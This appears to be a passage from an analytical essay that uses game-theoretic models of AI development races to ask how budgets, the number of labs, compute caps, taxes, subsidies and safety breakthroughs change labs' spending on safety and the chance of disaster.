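Other models express the same concern differently. The enmity e of Armstrong and colleagues corresponds to V/(V + d), so e = 1 when d = 0 and e = 1/3 when d = 2V. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. If a disaster is worth zero, W plays the same role as e. In this kind of model, the same ratio therefore describes labs that would cut corners because they hate losing and labs that would do so because they don't fear disaster enough.

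When d is high, labs can stay in the race even though they all expect to lose from it. At d = 2V, each of the two labs has an expected payoff of −0.125V. If one withdrew and the other responded by spending everything on safety, a disaster would still have a one-in-six chance, and the lab that withdrew would expect −0.33V. Both therefore stay in. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda says firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. The paper's abstract describes a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The basic model has a similar boundary, with the expected payoff turning negative when d passes about 1.4V for two labs and about 0.37V for five.

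### What the labs would agree to

Suppose the two labs could sign an enforceable agreement to use the same split. Each would win half the time whatever split they chose, since capability spending only determines who gets the prize. They could raise their expected prize only by improving safety, so they would spend almost all of their budgets on it. As capability spending approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 83 percent and each lab's expected prize rises from 0.33V to almost 0.42V.

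The agreement would need strong enforcement. If both labs agreed to spend 0.01 on capability and one secretly spent 0.1, that lab would win 91 percent of the time, and its expected prize would rise to about 0.76V. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly find that a world without weapons can't be an equilibrium in their models, because a side with very few weapons would take everything from a side with none.

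It is also odd for AI developers to agree to develop almost nothing, a result that arises because the model gives no value to getting AI sooner. To add such a value, suppose that a lab with capability spending x finishes after 1/x years, and that the prize loses value at 5 percent a year. With d = 0, the best agreement is then s = 4 and x = 1. The labs finish after a year, instead of the four months that x = 3 would take, and the safe probability is 80 percent. Valuing earlier arrival changes the best agreement a great deal but hardly changes the racing equilibrium, where s falls from 2 to about 1.97.

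Gan's results suggest that this fix may have little effect. In that model, three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, get through the dangerous period in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and have a 6 percent chance. The labs value time at 0.25 percent a month, and under a common rule they accept another month of delay whenever it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least that much. A racing lab accepts it only for a reduction of at least 8.3 percent. Delay is also more useful in Gan's model than in the basic one, because safety knowledge keeps building up while the labs wait. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, they would put 7.7 percent into capability research and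 face a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### More labs, and who can cause a disaster

If there are five labs instead of two, with R = 5 each and d = 0, each lab's safety spending falls from 2 to about 1.6 and the safe probability falls from 67 to 62 percent. Each lab's budget stays the same, so the industry's total budget rises from 10 units to 25.

The extra pressure comes from the factor (n − 1)/n. When a lab spends more on capability, it also raises the total that its share is measured against. This cancels half of the gain for a lab with half the total, but only a fifth for a lab with a fifth of the total. The factor can't rise above 1, so even with a huge number of labs the safe probability would be 59 percent.

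Gan finds a much stronger effect. When each lab keeps its own compute, it puts 11 percent into capability research with two labs, 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. The extra capability research uses compute that would have served customers, because Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. As long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes each of them more careful. In that model every player uses its technology, and the least careful player determines the risk for all. Adding rivals makes a small cut in safety less likely to win the contest, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each player.

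We can change the basic model's assumption about who can cause the disaster to see how much the result depends on it. The table gives the safe probability with R = 5 for each lab. In the second row, every lab's system has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, as in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model. The third row uses Polborn's assumption.

| Who can cause a disaster | Two labs, d = 0 | Five labs, d = 0 | Two labs, d = 2V | Five labs, d = 2V |
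|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 67% | 62% | 75% | 72% |
| Every lab, independently | 44% | 9% | 60% | 30% |
| The least careful lab (safest equilibrium) | 67% | 62% | 78% | 79% |

With d = 0, the labs within each row all spend the same amount on safety, about 2 when there are two labs and 1.6 when there are five. The probability of a safe outcome falls to 9 percent in the second row mostly because any of five labs can have an accident. If the five labs had kept their safety spending s at 2, the probability would have been only 13 percent.

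With d = 2V, each lab in the second row spends more on safety when there are five labs (3.7) than when there are two (3.5), yet the race becomes far more dangerous. Each lab spends more because it has to worry about its own accidents whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning is smaller. Polborn is therefore right that more competitors can make each one more careful, but that is reassuring only if extra labs don't also add chances of disaster. For AI, the independent version seems more realistic if a system can escape control during testing, and the winner-only version if the danger begins when one lab gets far ahead.

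### Checking the solution

A solution to an equilibrium condition isn't always an equilibrium. One reason is that the best choice may lie at an end of the range, where the two rates needn't be equal. This can't happen in the basic model, because a lab that spends nothing on capability can't win and a lab that spends nothing on safety can't collect. It can happen with the logistic rule, under which lab 1's odds against lab 2 are e raised to the power k(x₁ − x₂). With k = 0.05 and d = 0, the condition for two labs gives s = 5.8, which is more than the budget of 5. In the true equilibrium, both labs spend their whole budget on safety.

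Unequal budgets can also lead a player to put its whole budget into one use. In the guns-versus-butter model with the proportional rule and equally productive sides, a side spends everything it has on weapons if its resources are no more than a third of its enemy's.

The condition can also hold at a lab's worst nearby choice, because small moves bring no gain there either. A modeller rules this out by checking the second-order condition, which requires extra capability spending to bring a gain up to the solution and a loss beyond it. The basic model meets this condition because a lab's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. Polborn's model doesn't always meet it. One of its examples has a prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe and a contest exponent of 30. For five players, the formula gives a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. But a player that became 5 percent more reckless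 would raise that chance only to 33.6 percent, while raising its own chance of winning a safe contest from 20 to 52 percent. Its expected payoff would improve slightly, from −0.306 to −0.302, so the formula's answer isn't an equilibrium. The safest true equilibrium has a risk of about 38 percent. With two players, the formula's answer of 42 percent is an equilibrium, so the risk is still higher with two players than with five.

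The model may also have more than one equilibrium, but it has just one when the two budgets are equal and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one lab spent more on capability than the other, it would gain less from the next unit of capability than the other lab would, and lose more safety by funding it, so the two labs couldn't both be playing their best replies. Jensen and colleagues also rarely found several equilibria in their model, except where payoffs jumped.

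This changes under Polborn's assumption that the least careful lab determines the risk, because a lab then gains nothing by being safer than its rival. With two labs, R = 5 and d = 0, every common level of safety spending from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium, and the safe probability could be anything from zero to 67 percent. Polborn suggests that players who moved one after another would settle on the safest of these, but labs that choose at the same time may not. A single best-reply search will find only one equilibrium. If it starts at s = 1, it will stop there immediately, with a safe probability of 50 percent, so a modeller should try several starting points.

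## Changing the size of the budget

So far both labs have had a budget of 5. With two labs and d = 0, the equilibrium condition simplifies to s² + 3s = 2R, which gives safety spending for any budget:

s = (√(9 + 8R) − 3)/2

| Budget R | Safety spending s | Capability spending x | Safety share | Safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 67% |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 75% |
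| 14 | 4 | 10 | 29% | 80% |

Richer labs are safer, even though they put a smaller share of their budget into safety. The share falls because safety spending loses its value faster than capability spending does. In equilibrium, the rate for capability, 1/(2x), equals the rate for safety, 1/(s(1 + s)). As spending grows, the first falls as 1/x and the second roughly as 1/s², so labs have to increase capability spending much faster than safety spending to keep the two equal. The share of the next unit of budget that goes to safety falls from 29 percent at R = 5 to 18 percent at R = 14.

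The safety share is therefore a poor measure of safety when budgets differ. A regulator who ranked the four races in the table by safety share would put them in reverse order of safety. The computing power of OpenAI's data centres has grown about fourfold a year. Fourfold growth from R = 5 to R = 20 would cut the safety share from 40 to 25 percent but raise the safe probability from 67 to 83 percent. Further gains require much larger budgets. Cutting the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent means raising the budget from 14 to 54.

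All this assumes that four units of safety spending make a very capable system as safe as a weak one, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the basic model.

### When capability makes safety harder

The safety burden of capability, θ, measures how much more safety spending a more capable system needs. Jensen and colleagues include such a parameter in their model. To add it to the basic model, we replace the odds of a safe system, s, with s/x^θ. The chance that the winner's system is safe becomes

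s/(s + x^θ)

At θ = 0, this is the basic model. At θ = 1, a lab that doubles its capability spending must also double its safety spending to stay equally safe, and at θ = 2, it must quadruple its safety spending.

Write z for the odds s/x^θ. A lab that moves a little budget from safety to capability now lowers these odds in two ways, by spending less on safety and by building a system that needs more of it. The odds fall at a proportional rate of 1/s + θ/x, and the chance of a safe system falls at that rate divided by 1 + z. Setting this equal to the proportional gain in the chance of winning gives

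1/(2x) = (1/s + θ/x)/(1 + z)

Since s = z·x^θ, this simplifies to

z² + (1 − 2θ)z = 2x^(1−θ)

A bigger budget always leads the labs to spend more on capability, so its effect on safety depends on whether the right side grows or shrinks as x increases. The right side grows when θ is below 1, which improves the odds of a safe system, and shrinks when θ is above 1, which worsens them.

At θ = 1 the right side is always 2, so z = 2 and the labs choose s = 2x whatever their budget. The safe probability is therefore always two-thirds. This is the only case in which the safe probability, s/(s + x), equals the safety share, s/R.

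At θ = 2, two labs with a budget of R = 1.5 choose s = 1 and x = 0.5, which gives a safe probability of 80 percent. With R = 5.7, they choose s of about 4.6 and x of about 1.1, and the safe probability falls to 78 percent. The safety share rises from 67 to 80 percent even though the safe probability falls, so the share is misleading in the opposite direction from before. The table below gives the safe probability, with the safety share in brackets.

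| Safety burden θ | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (50%) | 67% (40%) | 80% (29%) |
| 0.5 | 57% (60%) | 64% (53%) | 70% (46%) |
| 1 | 67% (67%) | 67% (67%) | 67% (67%) |
| 2 | 79% (70%) | 78% (79%) | 77% (86%) |

Only comparisons along a row mean much, because differences down a column depend on the units chosen for x. When x = 1, x^θ equals 1 for every θ.

Safety falls so little at θ = 2 because the labs spend a smaller share on capability as their budgets grow, since a lab that builds a more dangerous system makes its own win less valuable. If they had kept a safety share of two-thirds while their budgets grew from 1.5 to 14, the safe probability would have fallen from 80 to 30 percent. With a very large budget, spending 1 percent more on capability raises a lab's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent and lowers its chance of a safe system by θ percent multiplied by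 the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when the chance of disaster is 1/(2θ), so at θ = 2 that chance never rises above 25 percent. Danger could explode in Aschenbrenner's growth model partly because society kept its shares fixed.

The dividing line for θ depends on how performance and safety grow with compute, so it isn't always at 1. In Jensen and colleagues' model, performance grows with capability compute raised to a power β, and safety grows with safety compute raised to a power α. If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by c, the odds of a safe system change by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so they improve only when θ is below α/β. The same threshold separates the two cases when budgets are fixed. If performance grows with the square root of compute and safety only with the fourth root, a burden of 0.5 is enough to cancel the safety benefit of a bigger budget.

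Nobody seems to have measured θ or α well enough to say which row of the table describes real labs. Jensen and colleagues cite many studies of how performance scales with compute, but only a little evidence from some safety benchmarks that safety follows a similar law. They also allow θ to be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, because people are unlikely to buy one that isn't both capable and safe.

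### More resources for each firm, or more firms

In the basic model, the effect of a bigger budget has the same sign no matter how many labs compete, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the sign depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that the project began with the question of whether there should be one AI firm or many, and only later became a study of what drives speed and safety.

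In that model, unlike the basic one, safety spending also delays artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift towards speed, which raises "conditional doom risk", presumably the chance of doom given that some firm reaches AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers conditional doom risk depends on which side of the critical market size the market is on. At that size, firms also go from expecting to gain from AGI to expecting to lose.

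According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then increase both safety and capability. This implies that extra resources raise the risk when the number of firms is above the critical size.

Why should the same number of firms mark both changes? A small race that includes time gives one possible explanation. Keep θ = 1, so that a lab which puts a fraction f of its budget into capability has a chance f of causing a disaster if it wins. Suppose each lab reaches AGI at a random time, at a rate of x per year, and the labs discount the future at a rate r of 5 percent a year. The prize is 1 and each lab loses d in a disaster. Lab i's expected payoff is

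(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) − d·Σf²)/(r/R + Σf)

where the sums run over all n labs. When all labs choose the same f, the equilibrium condition is

(r/R)(1 − 2(1 + d)f) + (n − 1)f − (2n − 1 + nd)f² = 0

The budget appears only in the first term, which vanishes when f = 1/(2(1 + d)). That is the equilibrium when n = 2 + 1/d, and at that number of labs the expected payoff is also exactly zero. With d = 0.5, the critical number is four:

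| Number of labs | Chance of disaster, R = 0.05 | Chance of disaster, R = 0.5 | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 27% | falls from 32 to 3.7 years |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | falls from 15 to 1.5 years |
| 8 | 36% | 37% | falls from 7 to 0.7 years |

When labs expect to gain from AGI, discounting gives them a reason to hurry, since a later gain is worth less. A bigger budget shortens the wait, which weakens this reason and lets them put more into safety. When they expect to lose, discounting gives them a reason to delay, since a later loss counts for less, and a bigger budget weakens that reason too. At the critical number they expect neither gain nor loss, so neither the timing nor the size of the budget matters.

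The example also reproduces the result about a fixed pool. If the labs share a total budget of 1, the fraction that goes to capability rises from 27 percent with two labs to 33 percent with four and 36 percent with eight. Multiplying the budgets by ten barely raises the danger in this example, even with twice the critical number of labs. The effects of extra resources may be larger in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and the critical number there needn't follow the formula 2 + 1/d.

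In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model adds market structure to Armstrong and colleagues' static race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh class both models as games in which firms decide once and for all. Firms in these games can't slow down after seeing a rival slow down, or punish one that speeds up. The results about budgets may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for labs to show restraint when they can watch each other.

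### Dividing a fixed pool in the basic model

The basic model also becomes more dangerous when more labs share the same resources, but for a different reason. Suppose the whole industry has 10 units, which the labs share equally, and d = 0:

| Number of labs | Budget of each | Safety spending of each | Total capability spending | Safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 67% |
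| 3 | 3.3 | 1.31 | 6.1 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 5.6 | 30% |

Splitting the pool among five labs instead of two cuts the safe probability from 67 to 45 percent, though total capability spending hardly changes. Having more rivals pushes each lab towards capability, but having a smaller budget pushes it towards safety, as in the basic model, and the two effects nearly cancel. The labs together still spend about 4 units on safety. With five labs, however, only the winner's 0.82 units reduce the risk, because nobody will use the other four labs' systems.

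Most of the 22-point drop in the safe probability comes from the smaller budgets. If five labs had 5 units each, the safe probability would be 62 percent, so stronger rivalry accounts for only about 5 of those points. If every lab can cause its own disaster, splitting the pool among five labs instead of two lowers the safe probability much more, from 44 to 2 percent.

The pool does shift towards capability if θ = 1, in which case each of n labs chooses s = nx/(n − 1). Going from two labs to five raises total capability spending from 3.3 to 4.4 and lowers the safe probability from 67 to 56 percent. Smaller budgets no longer lead labs to favour safety, so only the effect of rivalry remains. The basic model therefore contradicts the published result about speed only when the safety burden is light, and it too implies that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous.

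Polborn's model has no budgets to divide, and adding them weakens its reassuring conclusion about extra competitors. Under Polborn's assumption about who sets the risk, and with d = 2V, five labs with 5 units each are slightly safer than two, at 79 percent against 78. If five labs instead share 10 units, each puts 84 percent of its budget into safety, compared with 69 percent for two labs sharing the same amount. But the probability of a safe outcome is only 63 percent, because each of the five has so little to spend.

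Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. For the earlier results, Gan held the industry's total danger constant as labs were added, provided every lab chose the same research share, so adding labs changed only their incentives. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The pressure to race then peaks at three labs and is the same with five as with two, so five labs choose the same research share as two but produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk rises with every lab added.

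### What a compute cap would do

A cap on each lab's total compute reduces R. In the basic model, cutting both labs' budgets from 14 to 5 lowers the safe probability from 80 to 67 percent. At θ = 1 the cap has no effect on safety, and at θ = 2 it raises the safe probability by only about 1 percentage point. The cap slows the race in every case because capability spending falls, from 10 to 3 at θ = 0 and from 1.9 to 1.1 at θ = 2. Whether the cap is worthwhile may therefore depend mostly on how people use the extra time, which has no value in the basic model.

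Labs that also serve customers can weaken a cap on total compute by moving chips from customers to research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, whatever the total, so cutting compute slows capability without slowing safety. If the labs kept their shares fixed, halving everyone's compute would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 to 22 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. But Gan's equations also imply that the labs would take chips from customers to raise capability research from 50 percent of their compute to the 95 percent maximum. The dangerous period would then last about 18.3 months, almost the same as without a cap. The model surely overstates this effect, because its labs lose nothing by turning customers away.

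In the baseline case, a cap on capability compute alone raises the safe probability, while a cut to the total budget lowers it. A government could halve each lab's capability spending, from 3 to 1.5, by either method. If it cut each lab's total budget from 5 to about 2.8, safety spending would also fall, and the safe probability would drop from 67 to 57 percent. If it instead left the total at 5 and capped capability spending at 1.5, both labs would spend 3.5 on safety, and the safe probability would rise to 78 percent.

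Dean and Larsen propose this second kind of cap. In their example, a company reduces capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while non-capability research and misuse classifiers each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the safety gain would be smaller than in a model where compute has only two uses. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up stronger rules.

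The results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a total cap would lower conditional doom risk when the number of firms is above the critical size and raise it when the number is below. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To follow this advice, a government would need to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical size. In the small race with time, that depends on how much firms fear a disaster compared with how much they want the prize, which is hard to observe from outside.

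### Mergers and shared safety work

A merger reduces the number of labs and gives the remaining ones bigger budgets. In the basic model, the probability of a safe outcome is 45 percent with five labs of 2 units each. It would rise to only 50 percent if three of them closed and their resources left the industry, but to 67 percent if the five merged into two labs with 5 units each. Most of the benefit of merging comes from the winning lab having a larger safety budget. That part of the benefit shrinks as θ rises, and at θ = 1 closing three labs would help as much as merging them. A merger that leaves one large lab facing several small ones is harder to judge, since labs with unequal budgets choose different splits.

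Labs might get some of the same benefit by sharing their safety research while staying separate. If the winner could use all five labs' safety work and each lab kept spending 0.82, the winner would have about 4.1 units to draw on and the safe probability would be 80 percent. But each lab now has a reason to leave safety to the others. In the new equilibrium they spend only 1.1 units in total, and the safe probability is 52 percent. Sharing still helps, but much less than a merger into two labs.

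Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that pooling American compute in one project would speed up AGI development there and widen the lead over China. The United States could then use that lead to go more slowly later, so a faster project might mean less racing overall. A model with one fixed split can't represent this argument, because the project has to race first and use its lead for safety afterwards.

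Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other changes to the market can also help, at least in some environments. One is a cautious public project, which UChicago Harris says could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Another is a credible commitment by one firm to go more slowly, which should lead its competitors to slow down too. Commitment has the same effect in the basic model, but the effect is tiny. With R = 5, a lab that could commit first would spend about 2.9 on capability instead of 3. Its rival would then spend 2.99, and the first lab's expected prize would rise by about 0.1 percent.

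In Gan's model, rivals may not slow down in response to a small commitment, and a small prize can make them speed up. If one of three labs cuts its capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs.

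## Changing the prices of safety and capability

So far, a unit of safety has cost a lab the same as a unit of capability, but the two costs can move apart. A better testing method may let a lab get the same assurance from fewer chips, a government may pay part of the bill for safety tests, or a tax may make training runs more expensive. To include such changes, let x and s be the amounts a lab buys, p_x and p_s their prices, and M the money it has:

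p_x·x + p_s·s = M

When both prices are 1, this is the old constraint with M in place of R. A lab now compares what its next unit of money would do in each use. For two labs with θ = 0 and d = 0, the two proportional rates are equal when

1/(2·p_x·x) = 1/(p_s·s(1 + s))

Replacing p_x·x with M − p_s·s gives

s² + 3s = 2M/p_s

The price of capability, p_x, does not affect how much safety the labs buy. If p_x doubles in the baseline case, both labs still spend 3 units of money on capability, but each gets 1.5 units of capability instead of 3. Each still wins half the time and buys 2 units of safety. A tax on capability inputs would therefore slow this race without making it safer.

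This result relies on the proportional contest. Under the logistic rule, which depends on the difference in capability between the labs, a higher price shrinks the lead that a given sum can buy. With k = 1/3, two labs with M = 5 again choose s = 2 and x = 3. If p_x doubles, they choose s = 3 and x = 1, and the safe probability rises from 67 to 75 percent.

### Cheaper safety frees money for racing

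Halving the price of safety at M = 5 raises each lab's safety from 2 units to about 3.2, and the safe probability from 67 to 76 percent. But each lab also spends less on safety, 1.6 instead of 2, and puts the other 0.4 into capability. This gives neither lab an advantage, because both do the same.

If the labs had kept spending 2 on safety, they would have had 4 units of safety each and an 80 percent probability of a safe system. They spend less than that because, at that point, a little more money for capability would raise a lab's chance of winning at a proportional rate of one-sixth per unit spent, while the same money for safety would raise its chance of a safe system at a rate of only one-tenth. By shifting money from safety to capability, the labs lose about 28 percent of the possible gain.

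When a more capable system is harder to make safe, the relative price of the two inputs matters. At θ = 1, the ratio z = s/x satisfies

z² − z = 2p_x/p_s

If capability inputs cost 1, 3 or 6 times as much as safety inputs, s/x is 2, 3 or 4, and the probability of a safe outcome is 67, 75 or 80 percent. The size of the budget affects neither figure. The share of the budget spent on safety falls from 67 to 50 to 40 percent across these cases, so spending on safety is a poor guide to safety when relative prices change.

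Diversion also becomes more costly as θ rises. The table shows what happens when safety inputs fall to half price and M = 5:

| Safety burden θ | Safe probability before | If labs kept spending the same on safety | In the new equilibrium | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 78% | 72% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% | 79% | 89% |

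When the safety burden is heavy, labs hold back mostly because building a very capable system is dangerous, and cheaper safety gives them less reason to hold back. The capability they buy with the savings then makes their remaining safety spending less effective.

### Subsidies, taxes and general price rises

Doubling the price of capability changes the price ratio exactly as much as halving the price of safety, but it leaves the labs poorer instead of richer. As the previous section found, being poorer makes the race more dangerous when θ is below 1 and slightly safer when θ is above 1. The better of the two policies therefore depends on θ:

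| Safety burden θ | No change | Safety at half price | Capability at double price | Both at double price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 76% | 67% | 54% |
| 1 | 67% | 72% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 78% | 79% | 80% | 79% |

Doubling both prices, as in the last column, has the same effect as halving the budget M. For a lab with a fixed budget, the 30 percent rise in chip rental prices during 2026 would be equivalent to a budget cut of about 23 percent. In the baseline case, it would lower the safe probability from 67 to 62 percent.

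A government can combine the tax and the subsidy. Gan notes that Jones, in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks whether a tax on graphics chips should fund safety research. In the basic model with θ = 0, a tax of about 90 percent on capability inputs raises enough to sell safety inputs at half price. The labs end up with 3.2 units of safety and 1.8 of capability, and the safe probability is 76 percent, the same as with a subsidy paid from outside. At θ = 1, the tax has to be 200 percent to fund the same discount, but the labs then choose s = 4 and x = 1, and the safe probability rises from 67 to 80 percent. The tax takes back money that a subsidy alone would have freed for the labs to spend on capability.

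### A common price for computing power

Jensen and colleagues gave the most detailed treatment of prices in an AI race. Their developers have open spending, at a price r per unit of compute, and two production functions turn the compute into results:

performance = B·(capability compute)^β

odds of a safe system = A·(safety compute)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The basic model is the case where A, B, α and β all equal 1. Jensen and colleagues used the proportional contest and solved the model both with independent disasters and with disasters that only the winner can cause.

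Since r applies to all compute, changing it can't make safety cheaper relative to capability. The paper considers making all compute cheaper or more expensive, either for everyone or for one developer.

When the developers are identical, a higher price makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. This is the same threshold as for a smaller fixed budget, since a price rise also leads them to buy less compute for both purposes. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is 1. (A sentence in the paper's introduction gives the condition the wrong way round, but the formula and the worked example agree.)

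Jensen and colleagues found this numerically because they couldn't solve their equations by hand. For each conjecture, they computed the equilibrium under many combinations of parameters and accepted the claim if it held every time. They describe the claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. The common-price claim is easier to believe because it matches the fixed-budget algebra.

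### Giving one developer a discount

If disasters would badly hurt the developers, a large enough discount for one of them can make the race almost perfectly safe. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can't realistically compete, so it can put its cheap compute into safety. A small discount may reduce safety, however. As one developer's price falls, safety at first declines unless θ is low, and then rises towards certainty.

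Suppose that in the basic model θ = 1, d = 0 and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one of two otherwise equal labs gets everything at half price, the probability of a safe outcome rises from 67 to only 68 percent. It reaches 77 percent if that lab pays a tenth of the original price, and 91 percent if it pays a hundredth.

It also matters that a disaster harms the labs. If either lab could cause a disaster and d were zero, the lab that fell behind would have nothing to lose except a prize it was unlikely to win. It would keep taking risks, and the probability of a safe outcome would never exceed 50 percent, however rich the leader became. A trailing lab that also stood to lose from a disaster would put nearly everything into safety.

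Jensen and colleagues add that the claim depends on the prize being a fixed size. A developer that valued better AI for its own sake might keep trying to improve performance even after it had no serious competitors.

No government is likely to offer a 99 percent discount, so the choice of who gets a modest one matters more. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one with twice the other's productivity B, and offered half-price compute to one, both or neither. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible case. Subsidising the leader widens its lead and eases the competitive pressure on it, while subsidising the laggard narrows the gap and makes both cut corners on safety.

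If every developer can cause a disaster, it is still better to give the discount to the leader when θ is high. When θ is low, it is better to give it to the laggard, because both developers are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the laggard to cut back on it. When θ is very high, it is best to give neither developer a discount.

Whether it is safer to subsidise the more cautious developer depends on what "cautious" means. Jensen and colleagues first treated it as a belief that safety is hard to achieve, which in the model is a low estimate of A. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost trivial to achieve, it is safer to subsidise the cautious developer. If the two beliefs are closer, or if every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer may no longer be the safer choice.

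They also tried defining the cautious developer as the one with the higher disaster cost d. In many cases it was then better to subsidise the less cautious developer. When a reckless developer falls behind, it gives up a lot of safety to catch up, more than a cautious one would, and a discount removes its reason to do so. This recommendation is uncomfortable because a developer that expected such discounts would have a reason to look reckless, and the model has no stage at which it could.

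### Why a safety breakthrough may not make systems safer

In the basic model, a discovery that lets labs get twice as much safety from the same compute has the same effect as halving p_s. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe studied such discoveries in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation and Trager turned into an interactive web app. Modeling Cooperation's announcement of the app begins with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

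In that model, a developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance would be safer. But the developer can also move along the new curve to a system with higher performance and more risk, and competition gives it a reason to. This is risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave more dangerously when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, but Modeling Cooperation finds that competition between AI developers can remove the whole benefit of a breakthrough. Total risk can even rise, though only under assumptions about the contest and the breakthrough that the group considers unlikely to hold in practice.

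The exception is a developer already at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't spend its savings on more performance, so a safety improvement always reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may do the most good when companies aren't safety-conscious, because such companies are already pushing performance as far as they can.

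Risk compensation can occur even without rivalry. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* considers one lab that chooses a capability level C after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), and survival is worth C + k to the lab, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k = 0, the probability of survival is 37 percent no matter how much safety work the outsiders do. If k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of survival from 61 to 47 percent, because the lab triples its capability from 1 to 3.

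This changes if useful capability has an upper limit. If C can't exceed 3, a further doubling of S to 8 raises the probability of survival to 69 percent. The post suggests that aviation went through both phases. Safer aeroplanes first led to more crashes, because people began to fly in them, and later improvements made each flight much less likely to crash. The post also points out that safety concerns currently do little to hold AI labs back, which would make compensation weak now but possibly strong later.

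In the basic model, labs never completely offset a safety breakthrough at ordinary prices, because they also have to pay for capability. The offset is nearly complete when capability is so cheap that only the fear of an unsafe win holds the labs back. At θ = 1, if capability inputs cost a twentieth as much as safety inputs, a breakthrough that halves the price of safety raises the safe probability from 52 to 54 percent. Without the offset, it would have risen to 69 percent. If capability cost nothing, the labs would always raise x until it equalled s, and the safe probability would be 50 percent regardless of any safety breakthrough.

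A heavy safety burden combined with a large budget has a similar effect. At θ = 2 and M = 14, the labs lose about 93 percent of the possible gain, slightly more than at M = 5.

The basic model only partly supports the idea that breakthroughs help most when developers are reckless. At θ = 1, raising the disaster cost d from zero to 2V increases the share of the gain that labs lose from 61 to 78 percent, as Modeling Cooperation's argument implies. At θ = 0, the same increase in d reduces that share from 28 to 22 percent. Cautious labs lose more of the gain from a breakthrough only if the danger of capability itself had been restraining them.

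The performance boundary also has a simple counterpart. If a rule kept each lab in the baseline case at 3 units of capability, the lab could spend its savings from half-price safety only on more safety. Each lab would then buy 4 units of safety and reach the full 80 percent.

### Later estimates of the diversion

Gan measured a similar effect in the model of three racing labs described earlier, by making each month of safety research more productive. With a 25 percent improvement, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept half of their compute in capability research. Instead they raise that share to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. With safety research twice as productive, they race as fast as the model allows, and the chance is 44 percent rather than the 32 percent it would be if they kept the share at half. Across the improvements Gan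 tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The basic model's 28 percent at θ = 0 falls within that range, but the agreement is partly coincidental. Safety research has a fixed share in Gan's model, so the labs take the extra chips from their customers. They do this because a month of delay removes less danger when safety research is better. Gan's figures therefore support the claim that some of the gain is lost, but they provide little evidence of how much a lab with a fixed budget would divert.

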